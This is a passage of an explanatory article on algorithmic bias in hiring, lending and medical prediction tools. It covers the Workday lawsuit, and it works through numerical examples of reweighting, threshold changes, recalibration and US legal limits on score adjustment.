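Mobley's rejections do not prove bias by themselves. If an applicant had a 2% chance of an offer from each application, and the employers decided independently, 100 applications would all be rejected about 13% of the time. A rejection within hours suggests automation, but it could come from a simple non-AI rule set by the employer, such as a required licence.

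Mobley's résumé also lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and the applicants argue that this could have revealed his race. The language models that Karvonen and Marks tested made different decisions when a résumé listed Morehouse or Howard University instead of a mostly White college. However, the bias favoured Black candidates, and the experiments did not include Workday's software.

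The dispute over control arises from how employers use such products. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three features at issue. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

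The same software could have very different effects if one employer uses its match scores to decide which CVs to read first and another uses them to reject people. Workday's argument is somewhat persuasive in the second case, because the employer chose to use the scores that way. It is less persuasive if the scores themselves are biased, since a customer can't see or change how the developer trained the model. To divide responsibility, a court would need to know how the developer produced the scores and how each employer used them.

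In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that Workday's California headquarters gave the applicants enough basis to sue under that state's law as well. On 14 September they asked the court to let them sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants.

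Workday opposed the request on 10 November, arguing that the classes would cover millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. On the same day it asked the court to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. The judge had given that group preliminary approval in May 2025. Its members must show that the AI tools scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence that the tools did so. At a hearing due on 9 March 2027, the court will decide whether the applicants in the proposed classes can sue together.

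## At which stage should bias be corrected?

A correction usually works best at the stage where the bias entered. If managers rate every woman one point too low, better ratings remove the problem, while a lower cut-off for women only compensates for it on average. But organizations often can't change the early stages. A hospital that buys a finished program can't choose its label or training data, and an employer may have no better measure of performance than a manager's opinion.

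| Stage | Correction | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Predict something closer to it | A better label, at least for a sample of people | New labels can be slow and expensive to collect |
| Data | Add cases or new measurements | Access to people the records miss | Doesn't repair a biased label |
| Training | Reweight cases or penalise gaps | Each person's group, during training | Can teach a false pattern if the groups really differ |
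| Score | Recalibrate or move thresholds | Accurate outcomes for each group | Adds no information about anyone |
| Use | Change who sees the score and what they do with it | Staff time and good records | Habits can slip back |
| Whole system | Don't deploy it | A comparison with current practice | Leaves any human bias in place |

Changing the label has some of the best evidence behind it, because retraining the health-cost program to predict chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. To choose between labels, a developer can have someone directly measure the true need or ability of a few hundred people, then compare people from different groups who have the same value of a candidate label. If one group's need is consistently greater, the label understates that group's need.

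The form of the label matters too. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) cites research on tax audits in which the program selected very different taxpayers when it predicted the amount of misreported tax instead of whether that amount exceeded a certain sum. A hospital makes a similar choice when it decides whether to predict how many days patients will spend in hospital or whether they will be admitted.

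At the data stage, a developer can collect more cases, but must also decide how to handle missing values. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of patients from two groups, and 70% of the first and 60% of the second had a certain blood test. Dropping everyone without a result cuts the second group's share from 50% to 46%, and those who remain may be its sicker members. The developer could instead estimate the missing values. In medical research cited by Black and colleagues, estimation methods with very similar overall performance could still produce different gaps between groups.

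### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training. In this invented example, an employer has ratings for 600 men and 400 women, and 40% of all the ratings are good. If ratings were unrelated to sex, 40% of each group would have a good one. The developer divides that expected number by the actual number:

weight = expected records / actual records

| | Actual | Expected | Weight |
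|---|---|---|---|
| Men with good ratings | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| Men with poor ratings | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |
| Women with good ratings | 100 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Women with poor ratings | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |

In training, an error on a well-rated woman now counts twice as much as an error on a well-rated man. The program no longer learns that being a woman predicts a poor rating, because 40% of the weighted records in each group have good ratings.

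Reweighting helps only if the original difference was spurious. Applying the same weights to breast cancer data would teach a program that the disease is as common in men as in women. Reweighting also can't identify the individuals whom the raters misjudged. If managers gave poor ratings to 60 women who were good employees, those 60 stay in the data as examples of poor employees.

A developer can also add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

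total = average error + λ × gap between groups

The larger λ is, the more accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. Of the two versions of a program compared earlier, the first has an average error of 12% and a gap of 20 percentage points, and the second has an average error of 13.1% and a gap of one point. With λ at zero, the developer would choose the first version. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 14.0 and 13.2, so the developer would choose the second. No calculation can supply the right value of λ, because λ expresses how much the developer values fairness.

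### Who gains and who loses from a new threshold?

If a model's finished scores are wrong for one group, the hospital can recalibrate them. Suppose group A's scores are accurate, but 50% of group B's patients with a score of 0.4 turn out to be ill. The hospital takes group B patients who were not in the training data and calculates the share who were ill at each score. It replaces each of group B's scores with that share, so 0.4 becomes 0.5, and then checks the new scores on another set of patients. A threshold of 0.5 then represents the same risk in both groups.

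The hospital could instead leave the scores unchanged and use a threshold of 0.4 for group B. The decision would be the same for the patients who scored 0.4. Different thresholds can therefore be a way of applying one standard to everybody.

Separate thresholds are harder to justify when the scores are already accurate. In the next example, each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 120 are ill, but the program has less information about group B.

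| Score | Group A | Ill in group A | Group B | Ill in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 150 | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 250 | 50 |
| 0 | 750 | 0 | 600 | 0 |

The hospital scans everyone above a threshold of 0.5 and is considering three changes.

| Policy | Scans | Ill people found in group A | Ill people found in group B | Healthy people scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
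| Threshold of 0.5 for both | 200 | 90 | 30 | 80 |
| 0.5 for group A, 0.3 for group B | 300 | 90 | 70 | 140 |
| 0.3 for both | 350 | 110 | 70 | 170 |
| 50 scans moved from A to B | 200 | 60 | 50 | 90 |

Lowering only group B's threshold finds another 40 ill people in that group and gives 60 healthy ones a needless scan. Nobody in group A loses a scan. But 50 people in group A with a score of 0.4, 20 of whom are ill, still don't get one, although their risk is the same as that of the group B patients who now do.

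Using a threshold of 0.3 for everyone avoids that complaint and detects the most disease. It requires 350 scans and still detects 92% of cases in group A, compared with 58% in group B.

If the hospital has only 200 scans, it can give more to group B only by taking them from group A. Moving 50 scans, and choosing at random among people with equal scores, nearly closes the gap. But 30 ill people in group A lose their scan and 20 in group B gain one, so the hospital finds 10 fewer cases in total. Whether that is fairer depends on how one weighs equal chances for ill people against the number of cases found.

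### Changing the workflow or leaving the system out

A deployer that can't change the program can still change how its scores are used. In the example, the hospital could ask a doctor to examine group B's 350 patients with scores of 0.2 or 0.4, because the program can't separate the ill from the healthy among them. It could also have doctors check a random sample of unflagged patients every month to estimate how many cases the program misses in each group. Both measures take staff time, which the hospital may have bought the program to save.

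It is sometimes reasonable not to use a system, either because nobody can obtain accurate outcomes to test it against, or because it serves a group worse than current practice does and no available correction helps. Black and colleagues call the early decision about whether to build a system the *viability assessment*. They found very little research on how bias arises at this stage, and knew of no proposed method that anyone had evaluated in practice. The comparison with current practice matters because the existing process may also be unfair, as when an employer rejects a program and goes back to prejudiced interviewers.

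### Why developers tend to correct the model

Choosing the right correction requires knowing the cause of a bias, and people with technical training often struggle to identify it. Black and colleagues describe an exercise in a graduate course on machine learning ethics, where all 37 students had taken at least one earlier machine learning class. After a lecture of about 45 minutes on the pipeline, with examples of harm from each stage, the students formed small teams and chose a field. They then had 30 minutes to name a prediction task, a harm, its likely causes and possible remedies.

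Many had trouble with the first step. Some members of the organ transplant team described their task as deciding who *should* receive an organ, and others as predicting who *would* receive one. The child welfare team tried to explain harm to Black communities by noting that the tool recorded only three racial categories (White, Black and Other), but Black and colleagues saw no plausible way for that to cause the harm. The team proposed choosing training cases at random. Several teams blamed "biased data" and recommended collecting more data, which worked for the heart-attack detector but failed for the laboratory technicians.

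This was one class, with no comparison group and little time, so it doesn't show how often professional developers make the same mistakes. Black and colleagues say the results match their experience working with practitioners.

The same team searched for papers on fairness from 2018 to 2022 and found about 1,000, of which roughly 300 dealt with a specific stage of the pipeline. These focused mostly on the modelling stage, especially on methods for reducing bias there. The team found much less on problem formulation, deployment, monitoring or how the stages interact, and no tools to help developers see how their choices in preparing data, such as filling in missing values, would affect bias. A developer looking for a ready-made correction will therefore mostly find ones that adjust the model, whatever the cause of the bias.

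### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In one lending case, investigators worked at only one stage. In 2020 the consumer finance company Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax to have its lending model investigated. The NAACP was concerned that the model used educational details, such as which college an applicant had attended. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants, so they looked for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that performs as well with a smaller gap.

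The researchers ruled out many of the usual fairness techniques, apparently because using race to shape a model's behaviour could break the law. Instead, they built models from different combinations of features and measured each one's accuracy and selection gap. They used race only when comparing the finished models. The number of combinations doubles with each optional feature, so 20 features give 2²⁰, or more than a million, which is too many to try by hand.

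The investigators found a model with a smaller gap, but it performed somewhat worse. Relman Colfax argued that the loss was small enough for the two models to count as equivalent, though there is no rule for how small it must be. The search took so long that Upstart had updated its model before the search ended. Black and colleagues think that examining the whole pipeline might have produced a better model sooner. That is plausible, since the investigators never considered a different label, but nobody has tested it on Upstart's data.

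### Choosing between new data and a new label

AEquity, the tool mentioned earlier for comparing labels and planning data collection, is an attempt to find the cause before choosing a correction. It relies on an *autoencoder*, a program that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct the original. The developer trains the autoencoder on increasing numbers of cases from one group and plots how fast its mistakes decrease. The shape of the curve gives an estimate of how many cases a program would need to learn that group's patterns:

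AEq = log₂(estimated number of cases)

A difference of 1 between two groups means one needs twice as many cases as the other. The developer first compares the groups under each candidate label and prefers the label with the smallest difference, then combines the groups to see whether one needs more new cases than the other.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, first tried this on the health-cost data. Among high-risk patients, the AEq values of Black and White patients differed by 0.47 when the label was total cost, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many cases. When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. This result, from only 1,024 patients, agrees with the earlier finding by Obermeyer's team that chronic conditions are the fairer label.

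The researchers then used it to decide which chest X-rays to add to a training set of 30,000. The table gives the AUC before and after.

| Finding | White patients | Black patients | Reported reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.79 | 60.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 96.5% |
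| Pneumonia | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material) | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 29.0% |

The program improved for both groups on atelectasis and oedema, and it improved more for Black patients. The gap shrank by the largest percentage for enlarged hearts, but it was only about one point to begin with. For pneumonia, the gap shrank because the program got worse for White patients, and for consolidation the program got worse for everyone.

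The benefits were also smaller with a more powerful model. For pneumonia, AUC rose from 0.771 to 0.784 for Black patients and stayed the same for White patients, a clear but modest improvement. For atelectasis, AUC now fell slightly for both groups. The widest gap between the groups, for collapsed lungs, barely changed, with AUCs going from 0.818 and 0.744 to 0.808 and 0.737. For four of the nine findings, the tool recommended keeping the existing mix of patients, so nothing changed.

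In a third test, Gulamali and colleagues predicted deaths among 47,261 people in a national health survey. Predicting deaths within five years instead of one, and adding data from Black participants, reduced the racial gap by up to 80%. But the published values fit poorly with the tool's rule. White participants had the higher AEq (7.0 against 6.6), so under that rule the researchers should have collected more data from them.

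AEquity is quick to run and needs few cases, so it seems useful for narrowing the options, but it measures only how hard each group's data are to learn. Two groups' data could be equally easy to learn under a label that still understates one group's needs, so a developer would have to check the chosen label against the target. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can't identify the underlying cause of a bias, and that correcting a distorted label may require new, accurate labels that are expensive to obtain. They did not test the tool on hiring data.

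### When is a smaller gap not an improvement?

The pneumonia and consolidation results illustrate a common objection to fairness corrections, that they can achieve equality by making the better-served group worse off, which is hard to justify if nobody in the other group gains. A developer can guard against this by reporting each group's result before and after the correction, and rejecting any version that harms one group without helping another. This rule would have excluded the consolidation result. It doesn't settle cases like the 200 scans, where group B gains and group A loses because the hospital can't scan everyone.

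Critics also object that corrections make programs less accurate, and sometimes they do. The less discriminatory Upstart model performed worse, and Black and colleagues cite an automatic method for choosing features fairly that considerably reduced accuracy. But some measured losses are not real, because accuracy usually means agreement with the label. If prejudiced raters had marked down good technicians, a program that correctly identified those technicians would appear to make mistakes. Black and colleagues add that some trade-offs arise because the developer has intervened at the wrong stage, for example by adjusting the model to compensate for a poor label.

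A correction can also hide the cause of a bias. Suppose one manager takes two points off every woman's rating, another takes off none, and each rates half the women. The average markdown is one point. If the employer adds a point to every woman's rating, men's and women's averages match, and an audit comparing them would find no gap. But the first manager's ratings of women are still a point too low, and the second's are now a point too high. If the first manager then leaves, the extra point gives women an unfair advantage. Black and colleagues also warn that some common corrections can widen the gap they are meant to reduce.

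This is a good reason to look for the cause, but a weak reason to leave a known gap uncorrected in the meantime. A hospital can change a threshold in a day, while collecting new labels may take years, and patients whom the program misses can't wait. It makes sense to use the quick correction, record what it compensates for, and set a date to check whether it is still needed.

### What American employers may change

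US employers can't use every correction open to a hospital. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden them to adjust scores on job tests, set separate cut-offs or otherwise change the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) gives the example of a city that counts a written test for 75% of white candidates' marks and a field test for 25%, and reverses the weights for everyone else. A candidate with 80 on the written test and 60 on the field test would get 75 if white and 65 otherwise. Using different weights by race would break the law even if the city had good reasons. Recalibrating applicants' scores separately by sex would probably break it too, even if it made the scores more accurate.

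An employer can choose a single set of weights for all candidates, but the timing matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The city had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for discrimination. An employer that replaces a model before the next round of applications is in a better position, because it doesn't discard anyone's results.

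*Don’t let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) argues that employers may also use *banding*, which treats scores as equal if the difference between them is within the margin of error. If the margin is four points, applicants who score 91, 89 and 88 are tied, and one who scores 84 ranks below them. The employer then has to choose among the three on other grounds. Banding can help a group whose members often fall just short of the top score, but it can't correct a score that is ten points too low.

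The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the June opinion described earlier, lets an employer keep its original practice if the cost or effectiveness of a less discriminatory alternative is "reasonably debatable". A model like the one found for Upstart would probably not qualify as an alternative under that standard.

The opinion could also discourage employers from looking for alternatives voluntarily. It treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that picks the model with the smallest racial gap might therefore be taking a legal risk. Replacing a poor label looks safer if the goal is to predict performance better, since that goal is unrelated to race. The opinion does not cover age discrimination, and it does not bind the courts.

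Federal agencies have begun to act on this view. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the government's personnel office removed the 1978 guidelines from its hiring rules, effective 31 July 2026, although agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC withdrew its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action in the same month. It also planned to propose ending the requirement to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such records, an employer can't tell whether it has a gap to correct. The National Law Review suggests that employers keep the records anyway, since they may be needed to defend a lawsuit.

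### Why medicine has more freedom

The ban on group-specific cut-offs applies to employment, but doctors use such cut-offs routinely. The usual threshold for anaemia, for example, is 13 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood for men and 12 for women. A single threshold would either label many healthy women as ill or miss men who need treatment. Adjusting for race is more controversial, as the kidney and bowel cancer programs showed, but the argument is mainly about whether an adjustment reflects patients' real risk and improves their care.

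Medical software must still comply with anti-discrimination law, including the 2024 federal rule on tools that support patient care decisions. But the federal retreat on unequal outcomes extends beyond employment. National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) explains that the Justice Department no longer holds organisations that receive federal money liable for unintended unequal effects under its own Title VI rules. It isn't clear how much this change affects hospitals, because they deal mainly with the health department.

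### Tracing one gap to its source

Suppose a hospital uses a program to estimate from routine records who has diabetes, and invites anyone with a score of at least 0.3 for an examination. The hospital's records suggest that the program flags 80% of men with diabetes but only 60% of women with diabetes. Wang and colleagues' checklist can help staff list the possible causes. Its 11 questions cover six sources of bias, and include whether information is more often missing for one group. Staff would then need measurements to find out which cause is responsible.

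| Possible source | Check | Sign that this is the source | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label misses more of women's illness | Compare blood tests with recorded diagnoses | Fewer of the women with diabetes have it on record | Retrain on blood test results |
| The data say too little about women | Train on larger and larger samples and plot the AUC for each sex | Women's AUC is still rising, or has levelled off below men's | Add women's records if it is rising, or a new measurement if it has levelled off |
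| The score is too low for women | Compare scores with blood tests, by sex | Women with a score of 0.25 have diabetes more than 25% of the time | Recalibrate the score |
| The hospital uses the program differently from its developer | Rerun the program on the developer's test data, and compare flags with invitations | The gap is absent from the test data, or staff invite fewer of the flagged women | Correct the equipment or workflow, or set a local threshold |

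The hospital should check the label first, because every other check needs accurate outcomes. It gives blood tests to 2,000 men and 2,000 women chosen at random, whatever their scores, and finds that 200 people in each group have diabetes. The program has flagged 160 of the men with diabetes and 120 of the women with diabetes, so the gap is real. Of the same patients, 146 men and 143 women already had a diagnosis on record. That difference is well within chance, so the label is not the cause of the gap.

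Next, the developer finds that the AUC is 0.84 for both sexes and that doubling the training data has not changed it, so more records of women would not help. The gap also appears in the developer's original test data, and staff have invited nearly all the flagged patients of both sexes, so the hospital's use of the program isn't the cause either.

The remaining possibility is the score. People who scored between 0.2 and 0.3 had an average score of 0.25, which predicts that 25% of them have diabetes. That is correct for men, 25 of 100, but 42 of the 120 women have diabetes, or 35%, rather than the predicted 30. Women's scores in this range are therefore about 0.1 too low, and raising them by that amount brings all 120 women above the threshold. The program then finds 162 of the 200 women with diabetes, or 81%, compared with 80% of the men, but 78 women without diabetes have an examination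 they didn't need. The hospital should confirm the result on new patients and ask the developer why the scores were too low.

An employer would find the same problem harder to correct. It can't test the applicants it rejected, though it could interview a random sample of them. If it found that women's scores were too low, US law would probably bar it from raising only theirs. It would have to find out which features lowered the scores and have the developer retrain the program for all applicants.
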